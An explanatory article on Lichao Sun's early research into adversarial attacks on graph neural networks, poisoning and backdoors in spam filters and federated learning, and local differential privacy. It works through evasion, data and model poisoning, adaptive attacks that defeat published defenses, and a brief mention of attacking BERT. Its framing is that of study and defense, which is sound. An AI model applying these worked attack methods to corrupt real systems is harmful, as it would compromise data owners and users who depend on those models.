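# Lichao Sun's early research on attacks on graph data, poisoning and privacy in federated learning

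## Lichao Sun's research before large language models, and the ideas it uses

Lichao Sun is a computer scientist at Lehigh University who works on the security, privacy and reliability of machine learning. He is best known for TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark of trustworthiness in large language models. Before that, he spent several years working on malware detectors for phones, models that classify the members of a network, and federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without pooling their data. Three works from that period are closest in subject to the robustness and privacy parts of TrustLLM: a survey of attacks on graph data (2018), a survey of privacy and poisoning in federated learning (2020), and a method for adding privacy noise to federated learning (2020).

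Sun's homepage lists a bachelor's and a master's degree from the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and a doctorate from the University of Illinois Chicago, which he finished in 2020 under Philip S. Yu. He did research internships at Microsoft Research, Salesforce Research, Samsung Research America, Amazon Web Services and LinkedIn. He is now an assistant professor at Lehigh, where he leads the Lehigh AI Research Lab, and an adjunct professor at the Mayo Clinic.

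### Publications from 2016 to 2022

Sun's earliest papers are about Android malware. His author page in the bibliographic database CSAuthors has two entries for 2016: SigPID, which classifies apps by the permissions they request, and DroidClassifier, which looks at the network traffic they produce. A 2017 paper deals with training data that somebody else has spoiled, a problem that comes back in his later work.

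Researchers train malware detectors on known malware and a second set of apps that they assume are harmless, since the apps came from a trusted store and nobody has reported them. Some of those apps are undetected malware. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Contaminant Removal for Android Malware Detection Systems*, treated the second set as unlabeled instead of harmless. They first trained an ordinary classifier to tell the known malware from everything else. Then they divided every app's score by e, the average score that this classifier gave to a sample of the known malware. If e is 0.6, an app in the "harmless" set that scored 0.45, under the usual cutoff of 0.5, now scores 0.75, and the researchers remove it. The correction is exact only if the malware that analysts have already caught is a random sample of all malware. That is a strong assumption because malware writers try to avoid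 detection, but it is more plausible because much new Android malware at the time was old malicious code repackaged inside a harmless app.

Around 2018 Sun moved to graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. Several papers deal with influence maximization, the problem of choosing whom to reach first so that a message spreads as far as possible through a social network. Webis' author page, *Lichao Sun*, lists him first of four authors on one of these, from 2020. Other papers deal with privacy in networks. *Secure Deep Graph Generation with Link Differential Privacy* (2020), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, aims to release artificial networks that resemble a real one without revealing whether any particular link existed in the original. Sun is the last of its five authors.

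Sun was also attacking language models more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, March 2020) used misspelled words to attack BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. A 2021 paper dealt with copying models built on BERT, and *FedBERT* (2022) dealt with pre-training such models in a federated way. The later turn to benchmarks of chatbots was therefore less abrupt than it looks from the titles alone.

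Sun's share of this work varies a good deal from paper to paper. CSAuthors counts at least 252 papers by him between 2016 and 2025, far more than one person could lead, and in computer science the first author has usually done the largest share. Sun is first of seven authors on *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018), a survey he began as a doctoral student. He is also first of three on *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020), which developed the privacy method; his two co-authors worked at Samsung Research America. But he is fifth of eight on the survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020), and its corresponding authors are Lingjuan Lyu, Han Yu and Qiang Yang, so credit for its judgments belongs mostly to other people.

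### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The attacks these papers study are probably easiest to see in a spam filter. The filter learns from mail people have already sorted into spam and legitimate. It gives each word a spam score between 0 and 1, based on how often the word appears in each group, and classifies a new message by combining the scores of its most informative words.

An evasion attack changes the message, not the filter. In a common version, described by Lowd and Meek in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the spammer adds words that usually occur in legitimate mail, such as "meeting" or "attached", until the combined score drops below the cutoff. A person can still tell that the message is an advertisement. The padded message is an adversarial example, an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a trained model gets it wrong.

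A poisoning attack corrupts the training. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, ran one on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They supposed that an organization retrains the filter every week or so on the mail it receives. The attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words, and the organization labels them, correctly, as spam. SpamBayes computes the raw score of a word from two shares:

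score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Take "invoice", and suppose it occurs in 50 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 1,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.005/0.055, about 0.09. Now the attacker gets 100 more messages with "invoice" into the spam pile. The score rises to about 0.66, and honest invoices start to look like spam.

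Nelson and colleagues made the filter useless by putting a whole dictionary, instead of one word, in the attack messages, and they needed to control only 1% of the training messages. They acknowledge that this figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were huge. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail put together. An attacker with a narrower aim can use fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid needs only the words that the bid is likely to contain.

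Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker gets messages containing an odd phrase, "copper teapot", into the training data labeled as legitimate. The filter works normally until the attacker sends spam containing that phrase, known as the trigger, and that spam gets through. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), observes that backdoor attacks require control over data both during training, to plant the trigger, and afterward, to present it again. This backdoor also requires some of the attacker's messages to be labeled legitimate. The dictionary attack did not, because Nelson and colleagues assumed that everything the attacker sent would be labeled "spam".

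Evasion and poisoning were established ideas when Sun started publishing. NIST dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the first poisoning attacks in cybersecurity to 2006.

### How a graph neural network averages over neighbors

A filter of this kind judges each message by itself. A graph neural network also uses the links between the things it classifies. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features; for an account on a social network these might be its age and how often it posts. In each layer of the network, every node collects the features of its neighbors, averages them with its own, and passes the result through a transformation that the model has learned:

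new h(v) = σ(W · average of h(u) over v and its neighbors)

Here h(v) is the list of numbers for node v, W is a table of weights learned during training, and σ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the basic version; other designs weight some neighbors more than others, or add the features instead of averaging them.

In a simplified version without W and σ, each account has a single number for how suspicious it looks. A fraudulent account at 0.9 has two neighbors, at 0.8 and 0.7. The average of the three is 0.8, so a model with a cutoff of 0.6 flags the account. If the owner then befriends two ordinary accounts, each at 0.1, the average over all five is 0.52 and the model no longer flags the account, although its own number is still 0.9. Sun and colleagues open their graph survey with a similar case, in which a person disguises himself from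 a credit-scoring model by adding a friendship link.

Adding those links is an evasion attack if the owner does it after training, and a poisoning attack if the links are in the graph the model trains on and distort what it learns.

A second layer repeats the averaging with the new numbers. Each neighbor's number now includes a share of its own neighbors' features, so the result for a node depends on accounts two links away, and an attacker can influence it through an account the target has never dealt with. The model can use the final numbers to label a node, predict whether two nodes are linked, or, after another round of pooling, label a whole graph such as a drug molecule.

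### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the data stay with the participants, which may be a few hospitals or, for Google's Gboard keyboard, a very large number of phones. In each round, the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current model. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back the changed weights. The server averages the weights, position by position, to produce the model for the next round. This procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. In a variant called FedSGD, the participants report after every training step, which takes more communication.

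For example, the server might send out a model in which one weight is 0.50. Three hospitals train the model and return values of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 for that weight. The server averages these to get the new value, 0.55, and does the same for every other weight in the model, possibly millions of them.

The advantage is that the server never receives a patient record, but this also means it has no direct way to check where a number came from. If the third hospital returns 10 instead of 0.70, the average jumps to 3.65. That hospital can produce any average t by sending 3t − 0.95, provided it knows or can guess what the other two will send. Lyu and colleagues point out more generally that one compromised participant is enough to manipulate a plain average arbitrarily. Tampering with the weights is called model poisoning. A participant can also do damage by following the procedure faithfully on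 data it has falsified, which is data poisoning, as with the spam filter. Researchers call a participant that may send the server any values at all a Byzantine participant.

### Local differential privacy and the privacy budget

Keeping the data at home does not keep them secret, because the weights that a participant sends can reveal a fair amount about the data behind them. One remedy is for each device to add random noise to its report before sending it. Local differential privacy is a way of stating how much protection the noise gives. A randomized procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two possible true values x and x′ and any report Y,

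Pr[M(x) = Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = Y].

This means that no true value makes any given report to the server more than e^ε times as likely as another true value does. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0 the report carries no information about the person. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is so loose that the formula alone guarantees very little privacy. The local form of differential privacy doesn't require anyone to trust the server, unlike the original form, in which a trusted party collects the true data and then adds the noise.

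Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, and each person's phone answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has cheated as from someone who hasn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a person had cheated should raise that estimate to 75% after seeing a "yes". The server can still estimate how many people in the group have cheated. If 30% have, about 40% of the phones will answer "yes", and the server can calculate the 30% from the 40% and the known probabilities. The noise largely cancels in a large average, so the method suits federated learning, where the server only needs averages.

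Privacy weakens when the same person reports more than once. Suppose a phone sends two reports about the same value, with fresh noise each time, at levels ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of seeing both reports is the product of their probabilities, so the largest possible ratio between two true values is e^ε₁ · e^ε₂, which equals e^(ε₁+ε₂). The epsilons add up, and researchers call their total the privacy budget. In the tax survey, two "yes" answers from one phone raise the odds of cheating to 9 to 1, and five raise them to 243 to 1. The total is far larger for a neural network. If a participant sends a million weights, each with ε = 1, the total is a million after one round, and the next round adds to it.

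This sum matters most when the server can link reports from the same person. If it receives five answers and cannot tell whether they came from one phone or five, it cannot multiply the odds for any one person. Sun and colleagues therefore designed LDP-FL so that participants send their weights separately and anonymously, and they argue that the budget then does not accumulate.

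## The survey of attacks and defenses on graph data

When Sun and colleagues posted the first version of their graph survey in December 2018, there was little research to survey. Its table of attacks has seven entries, three of them papers then under review for a 2019 conference. Although the title mentioned both attack and defense, the text had no section on defense. The final version covers more than 100 papers, and Sun and colleagues also keep a public online list with links to new papers and their code. The author list changed with the revisions, from four names in the first version to eight in the journal version, which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in 2023.

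### Why attacks on images do not carry over

Both versions give two reasons for treating graphs separately. The first is that links are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can calculate the gradient, which shows the direction of change in each pixel that hurts the model most, and then shift all the pixels slightly in those directions. A link is either present or absent, so someone attacking a graph has to choose among many whole changes. Cora, a standard test graph, has 2,708 research papers as nodes and citations as links. It contains about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are roughly 5 × 10³⁰ ways to pick five pairs and add or remove the link in each.

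The second reason is that "imperceptible" has no obvious meaning for a graph. A photo looks the same if every pixel changes by less than 1%, but people do not inspect a network of a million accounts by eye, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people would hardly notice most changes to such a network. Researchers usually just count the changed links. This is crude, because one new link changes an account with two friends more than an account with 500. Some attacks also preserve the degree distribution, meaning the number of nodes that have one link, two links and so on. For networks that change over time, Sun and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker to the amount of change the network normally undergoes. They also criticize most attacks for being imperceptible by only one measure, since a defender using another might detect them.

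### One formula for evasion and poisoning

Early papers each described their attack in their own notation, and the survey's main theoretical contribution is a formula that covers them all:

max over Ĝ in Φ(G) of Σᵢ L(f_θ\*(cᵢ, Ĝ), yᵢ), with Q(Ĝ, G) < B

where θ\* is the θ that minimizes Σⱼ L(f_θ(cⱼ, G′), yⱼ)

G is the original graph, and Ĝ is the changed graph, which the attacker picks from Φ(G), the set of changed graphs available to them. Q measures the distance between the two graphs, and B is the limit on that distance. (Sun and colleagues write this limit as ε, which is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) The model f, with parameters θ, classifies an item c whose true label is y. The loss L is large when the model gets the label badly wrong, so the attacker wants to maximize it.

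The second line is ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ\* that best fit the graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the original graph and poisoning if G′ is the changed graph Ĝ. The attacker's problem is much harder to solve exactly in poisoning, because each candidate graph produces a different trained model.

Invented numbers can illustrate the survey's credit-scoring example. A lender's model averages an applicant's own score with the scores of everyone linked to the applicant, and approves anyone who reaches 0.5. An applicant who ought to be refused has a score of 0.4 and two neighbors, at 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, so the model refuses. Suppose the limit allows one changed link. Dropping the neighbor at 0.3 raises the average to 0.45, which is still too low. Adding a link to someone at 0.9 raises it to 2.1/4, or 0.525, so the model approves, as it would with any new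 neighbor at 0.8 or above.

This is an evasion attack because the cutoff stays at 0.5. Suppose the lender then retrains the model on the altered graph, and the model sets its cutoff halfway between the averages of one known good payer and one known defaulter. The good payer is the same person at 0.9, whose only neighbor before the attack was at 0.5, giving an average of 0.7. The defaulter's average is 0.3, so the original cutoff was 0.5. The new link also counts toward the good payer's average, which drops to 0.6, and the retrained cutoff falls to 0.45. The applicant now passes by a wider margin, and anyone else with an average between 0.45 and 0.5 now passes too.

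Retraining can also work against the attacker. If the known defaulter had made a similar link and their score had risen from 0.3 to 0.5, the new cutoff would be 0.55 and the model would refuse the applicant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* that poisoning mostly works badly for this reason. Later measurements suggest that retraining tends to help the attacker instead, at least against models without a defense. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested Nettack, a well-known 2018 attack that makes changes around a chosen node one at a time, each time picking the most damaging one it can find. With one changed link, it fooled models on about 28% of the targets without retraining and about 32% with it.

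### How the survey classifies attacks

Sun and colleagues sort attacks by several criteria. The main ones are below, with the credit applicant as an example.

| Criterion | Categories | The credit applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Links, nodes or features, sometimes with overall statistics of the graph held fixed | One added link |
| Stage | Evasion or poisoning | Evasion, unless the lender retrains |
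| Knowledge | White-box (everything about the model), grey-box (some of it), black-box (only its answers to queries) | Grey-box, if the applicant knows roughly how the model uses links |
| Goal | Availability (make the model worse overall) or integrity (change the result for particular targets) | Integrity |
| Task | Classifying nodes, predicting links, classifying whole graphs | Classifying nodes |

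Most of the work they found was white-box and dealt with classifying nodes. They regard working black-box attacks as the most dangerous because they require the least knowledge. The final version also covers backdoors, in which the attacker plants a small pattern of linked nodes in the training graphs as a trigger.

Chen and colleagues adopted most of this classification, with credit, and their formula is nearly the same. They added useful detail about what an attacker can do in practice. For example, a customer of an online shop can add links by buying things but usually can't delete a purchase record. Attackers can also "rewire", removing one of a node's links for each one they add, so its number of links stays the same.

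### The defenses and their limits

Chen and colleagues also complained that Sun's group had left defense "unexplored". That was fair of the 2018 version, but the final version has a full section on defense, covering two main families of methods and a mix of others.

The first family is adversarial training, which puts an attacker inside the training process:

min over θ of max over Ĝ in Φ(G) of Σᵢ L(f_θ(cᵢ, Ĝ), yᵢ)

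Adversarial training alternates between finding a harmful change to the graph and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the harm. The version that needs the least computation drops links at random, and it helps only slightly. Sun and colleagues say that models trained this way can resist the kinds of changes used in training, and that some also did well against other attacks.

Defenses in the second family are meant to detect the attack. Researchers had noticed that attackers mostly add links rather than remove them, often between dissimilar nodes. A defense called Jaccard-GCN therefore takes each pair of linked nodes, divides the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has, and deletes the link if the result is too low. Another, RGCN, keeps all the links but gives less weight to nodes whose representation is very uncertain. Sun and colleagues also put robustness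 certificates in this family, although these prove that no change within a stated limit can alter a node's label, rather than detect attacks.

Among the other defenses, SVD-GCN simplifies the graph, keeping its broad pattern and discarding the fine detail, where most of Nettack's changes show up. Pro-GNN learns a cleaned-up graph and the model together.

Sun and colleagues list several weaknesses of this work. Nearly all of it protects node classification, mostly in graph neural networks. Few researchers had checked whether their defenses could run on very large or changing networks. Each group also chose its own experimental settings and measures, so nobody could compare the results fairly. Sun and colleagues conclude that no one could yet say "what attack or defense is the best benchmark in this domain", and recommend building a common benchmark.

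A common benchmark would have solved only part of the problem. In the survey's formula, f is the model under attack, so an attacker facing a defended model should maximize that model's loss. Most researchers instead computed an attack on an ordinary model and reused the resulting graph, so the attack was optimized for a different f. The survey's table of defenses reflects this practice, since some entries list no attack and the rest usually list an existing one such as Nettack. Sun and colleagues knew of the danger and had already mentioned in their 2018 introduction that adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense, had shown how hard it is to defend image classifiers.

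### Attacks designed against the defenses

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) ran the missing test of defenses against attacks designed for them. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defenses into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, including Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, RGCN and Pro-GNN. For each one, they designed attacks with full knowledge of the model, its parameters and the defense, and compared them with attacks computed on an undefended GCN, the basic averaging model.

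The researchers used two citation networks, Cora ML and Citeseer, each with five different splits into training and test data. In one set of experiments, the attacker tried to lower accuracy on the whole test set by changing up to 15% of the graph's links. In the other, the attacker targeted single nodes, 120 per split, with a budget of up to twice the number of links the node had. The researchers measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, so that the results wouldn't depend on one budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores links, since below that level a defender would do better to use that model instead.

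The adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average. Almost half of the defenses did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbors with something close to a median, kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had first tuned the defenses for robustness.

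SVD-GCN failed worst, with its accuracy on Cora ML falling below 24% after changes to just 2% of the links. Nettack does poorly against it because the simplification step removes most of the links Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues worked out that new links fitting the graph's broad pattern would survive that step, and gave them more weight in the search. Links to nodes that already had many connections worked especially well. A first working attack took them about three days. For Jaccard-GCN it took half an hour, because an attacker who knows that the defense deletes links between dissimilar nodes can add links between similar ones. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure of graph defenses in general. Most rely on one property to separate malicious links from legitimate ones, so an attacker only has to add links that match legitimate ones on that property.

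Mujkanovic and colleagues gave their attackers more knowledge than real attackers would normally have, so the 40% is a worst-case figure. But their figures are only upper limits on robustness, because a better attack could lower them.

Two years later, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) introduced a better attack in *EvA*. It uses no gradients and returns to the survey's starting point, that graph data is discrete. A gradient estimates the effect of changing one link slightly, and they found that this estimate can have the wrong sign when the link is fully added or removed. Two changes that each hurt the model can even help it when made together. Their method starts with many random lists of links to flip, keeps the lists that lower accuracy most, combines parts of them, makes some random changes and repeats. It lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier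 attack, and it needs only the model's outputs.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also avoided a flaw in much of the earlier testing by training on one part of the graph and attacking another. A model trained on the whole clean graph, as most of the models in the survey were, can resist an evasion attack perfectly by memorizing the original links, which doesn't help with nodes that join later.

### What a common benchmark found

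Ngo and colleagues ran the kind of standardized comparison that the survey had called for, with more than 453,000 experiments on seven attacks, eight defenses and six datasets. On the three graphs in which linked nodes tend to be alike, the best performer was GNNGuard, a defense built into the model that filters out links between dissimilar nodes. Changing a single link fooled it on only about 5% of targets in evasion attacks and 6% in poisoning attacks. On Cora, for example, Nettack's success rate in evasion was 29.6% against a plain GCN and 6.8% against GNNGuard.

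This is consistent with the findings of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who tested seven defenses, including GNNGuard, and found that all of them lost a large part of their reported advantage. Ngo and colleagues assumed that neither side knows the other's methods, and left out attacks designed to get around a particular defense. They did run one general-purpose attack directly on the defended models, and it did only marginally better than when they computed it on an ordinary model. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had to alter their attacks for each defense, sometimes extensively, before they worked. GNNGuard is therefore a reasonable choice against an attacker who doesn't know it is there, but a much more doubtful one if the attacker does.

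Two other findings suggest that the older literature had also overrated the attacks. Ngo and colleagues included a crude attack that picks links using only the nodes' features and numbers of connections. It was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons against defended models. The usual way of choosing targets also includes few well-connected nodes. These are hard to attack with a handful of changes because the model averages over many neighbors, so each new one has little effect. Even without a defense, the attacks fooled models on only 5% to 28% of such nodes.

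A perfect score can also be misleading. On the Chameleon graph, where linked nodes are often different, GNNGuard had a failure rate of zero against every attack because it had deleted all the links, so the attacker had nothing left to influence.

### Newer models and defenses

Some recent graph models use a language model to turn the text attached to each node into features. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tested such models on four datasets and found that they withstood targeted poisoning of the links better than a baseline without these features. This seems plausible because a model that learns more from a node's own text can rely less on the node's neighbors. But the tests used existing attacks, including Nettack, and did not poison the text.

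Adaptive attackers did much better against graph foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then reused on new graphs. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested four ways of hardening them, and all four failed against an attacker who knew the defense. Detecting the attack worked better. On one model, the detector ranked an attacked input as more suspicious than a clean one about 87% of the time (chance is 50%), even when the attacker tried to evade it. On another, the attacker could bring the detector close to chance, but only by cutting the attack's success rate from 37% to 12%. The detector was much weaker on a third model, at 66%.

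Some developers of new defenses now run adaptive tests themselves. *RGDM* (2026) adds synthetic graph structures to the training data of an existing defense, SG-GSR. The improvement over SG-GSR alone remained statistically significant on every dataset when the attacker knew about the added structures and attacked the final graph. The paper claims this only for the attacks it tested at one fixed budget, and notes that most researchers still attack the graph before applying the defense.

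## Poisoning and privacy in federated learning

In citations of *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020), "Sun et al." refers to Gan Sun of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, not Lichao Sun. This early paper treats poisoning as a two-level problem much like the one in the graph survey. Lichao Sun's main works on the subject are LDP-FL and the survey led by Lingjuan Lyu and Han Yu.

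### How one participant controls an average

One dishonest participant can set a plain average to any value, as the third hospital could in the earlier example. Lyu and colleagues give the general formula. With n participants, an attacker who wants an average of u sends

n·u − (the sum of the other n − 1 updates).

Suppose nine participants send +1 for some weight and the tenth wants an average of −1. The tenth sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19, which brings the average of all ten to −1. The weight then goes down, although the other nine participants sent updates to raise it.

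Lyu and colleagues argue that model poisoning, of which this is an example, subsumes data poisoning. Falsified data can only affect the shared model through the update they produce, and someone who can send any update can send that one. The reverse doesn't hold, because some updates cannot come from any data. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) give the example of max(x, y), whose slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so an attacker who only controls the data can never make it −19.

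### The median and Krum

The server can defend itself by taking the median of the reported values for each weight instead of the average. In the example, the median is +1, and it would still be +1 if the −19 were −19,000.

Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. The server assumes that at most f of the n participants are Byzantine. An update's score is the sum of its n − f − 2 smallest distances to other updates, and the server keeps only the update with the lowest score. With ten participants and f = 1, each score is the sum of seven distances. Each honest update in the example has seven others at distance 0, so it scores 0, while the attacker's scores 7 × 20 = 140. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

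Lyu and colleagues state that Krum can withstand up to 33% malicious participants, but the condition they give for it, n ≥ 2f + 3, allows 48 attackers among 100 participants. Their table of defenses also puts the limit just below one half.

In practice, an attacker may not need anything like that many. Honest updates differ because participants have different data, so an attacker can send values near the edge of the normal range, for many weights at once and in round after round. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the robust rules are "quite brittle and can be easily circumvented", citing attacks that beat both Krum and the median. As with the graph defenses, the damage came from attacks designed with the defense in mind. (Sun later co-wrote FedSecurity, a benchmark for comparing such attacks and defenses.)

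Krum can also greatly reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, with 1,000 participants whose data differed. The plain average reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Krum probably does so badly because it keeps only what one participant learned in each round.

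### How many participants an attacker could control

Researchers had usually tested attacks with up to 25% of participants compromised, and defenses with up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, pointed out that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires the attacker to break into each phone and keep malicious code working through app updates.

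They then designed attacks stronger than the existing ones and tested them at those levels against plain averaging, using the datasets FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records).

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

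Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which seems generous for the last column. One participant in 10,000 lowered the model's accuracy on FEMNIST by about ten points, and elsewhere in the paper they describe a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a real product. The cost argument isn't conclusive either. They estimate about $25 for a phone, so 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of Gboard's installations, would cost $2.5 million before other expenses, which a government could afford.

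Their case for defenses that take little computation is stronger. With a robust rule in place, attacks by even 1% of participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. One rule that did well was norm bounding, in which the server scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the −19 in the earlier example becomes −1 and the average is +0.8. Limiting how much data each participant can contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

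Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in small groups of institutions, such as hospitals. They thought model poisoning unlikely there, because the participants sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. Lyu and colleagues accepted these findings in a revised version of their survey, and concluded that poisoning is most likely in exceptional cases where institutions have a strong incentive to cheat. But Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors, which leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

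### How LDP-FL adds noise

The other half of the survey covers what updates reveal about participants' data. Some attacks can reconstruct the training data from an update, but Lyu and colleagues note that two of the best known handled at most eight examples at a time, while participants normally train on all their data before sending an update. LDP-FL is meant to give a privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on how good such attacks become.

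In LDP-FL, each participant first clips every weight w to a range from c − r to c + r. The participant then reports one of two values,

c + r·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) or c − r·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

and chooses the higher one with probability

[(w − c)(e^ε − 1) + r(e^ε + 1)] / [2r(e^ε + 1)].

If w = 0.03, c = 0, r = 0.075 and ε = 1, the participant reports +0.162 with probability 0.59 and −0.162 otherwise. Both values are outside the weight range of −0.075 to 0.075, but they average out to 0.03 over many repetitions. This protects privacy because any weight in the range can produce either value. A participant whose weight is at the top of the range reports +0.162 with probability 0.73, and one at the bottom does so with probability 0.27. The ratio of these two probabilities is e, about 2.7, which is the most that ε = 1 allows.

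The price is a lot of noise. A single report is typically off by about 0.16, more than five times the weight itself. Averaging over 100 participants reduces the error to about 0.016, and over 500 to about 0.007, so the method needs many participants. Sun and colleagues used more of them for the harder tasks, as well as a larger ε:

| Dataset | Participants | ε per weight | Accuracy | Loss due to noise |
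|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 1 | 96.24% | 0.97 points |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 200 | 4 | 86.26% | 1.32 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10 | 61.46% | 1.09 points |

The low figure for CIFAR-10 therefore has little to do with the noise. The network was small, and each participant had only 100 images.

The paper's clearest technical contribution is how it sets the range. The noise is proportional to r, and the layers of a deep network have weights of very different sizes, so a range wide enough for one layer can add noise much larger than the weights in another. Sun and colleagues had the server calculate a separate range for each layer after every round and send it out with the new model. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, accuracy was 60.37% with these adaptive ranges (slightly below the figure they report elsewhere for the same setting) and 14.28% with a fixed range of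 −1 to 1. Guessing would give 10%. None of the other fixed ranges they tried raised accuracy much above 20%. On MNIST, whose network had only two layers, the adaptive ranges made no real difference.

### Whether the privacy budget stays small

The ε in these results applies to one weight in one round. If the server can link a participant's reports, the total privacy budget is ε times the number of weights times the number of rounds. For a network with 100,000 weights trained for ten rounds at ε = 1, the total is one million.

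To prevent linking, each participant in LDP-FL splits its update into single weights, labels each weight with its position in the network and sends it after a random delay. Without the delays, the server could tell that thousands of weights arriving at once came from the same participant. Participants also hide their identity from the server, for example with a VPN or the anonymity network Tor. Sun and colleagues argue that these measures keep the privacy budget at ε.

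This makes the privacy guarantee depend on the network as much as on the noise. A company that runs the server may also have written the app on the phone, and could identify the phone in other ways. Sending weights separately also requires each participant to send 100,000 anonymous messages per round for the neural network above. Sun and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU, so they did not test how the method would work over a real network.

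Even perfect anonymity would leave another gap in the privacy guarantee. The paper's proofs cover the noise on a single weight, and Sun and colleagues argue the step to a whole model only in words. Suppose a participant trained one of two models that differ by 0.03 in every weight, and the server tries to determine which. For any one weight, the sum of 100 participants' reports has a typical error of 1.6, so a difference of 0.03 is too small to detect. But when the server combines all 100,000 sums, the difference accumulates faster than the noise and reaches about six times the typical error. A server that already knew the other 99 models could therefore tell the two apart almost every time, without linking any reports. Such a server is unrealistic, but differential privacy is supposed to hold regardless of what the attacker already knows.

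Sun and colleagues compare their 96.24% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 with a 2017 method that reached 78% with 100 participants at ε = 8. These ε values aren't directly comparable, because the 8 covers a participant's entire contribution over the whole of training, while the 1 covers a single weight. The accuracy figures show that the noise does little harm to the model, but not that LDP-FL is more private than the older method.

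### Why robust aggregation conflicts with shuffling

Lyu and colleagues write that there is "an inherent conflict between privacy and robustness", because defenses against poisoning usually require someone to inspect what participants send. LDP-FL, from the same year, is a good example. Its shuffling is designed to hide which numbers came from the same participant, but the poisoning defense Krum has to compare whole updates, so the server must know which 100,000 numbers belong together.

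The median doesn't have this problem, since it handles each weight separately, but it gives a poor estimate from LDP-FL's two-valued reports. If 100 participants all have a weight of 0.03, about 59 report +0.162 and 41 report −0.162. The average is close to 0.03, but the median is +0.162, more than five times the true weight. The reports only make sense when the server averages them, and averaging leaves federated learning open to attack. Anonymity also makes it hard for the server to check that nobody has sent several values for the same weight.

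On the other hand, the two-valued reports limit an attacker's influence. An attacker cannot send −19, because the server would reject anything except the two permitted values. The limit is looser than it would be without noise, though. An attacker who always sends −0.162 has about twice the influence of one limited to the original range of ±0.075. Stronger privacy gives a dishonest participant more influence over the average. At ε = 0.1, the permitted values are about ±1.5, which gives the attacker about 20 times the influence the original range would allow.

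Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested LDP-FL and found that raising ε made the model both more accurate and harder to poison. With plain averaging, two attackers among 20 participants raised the error rate on MNIST from 11% to as much as 89%, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, they raised it from 22% to 86%.

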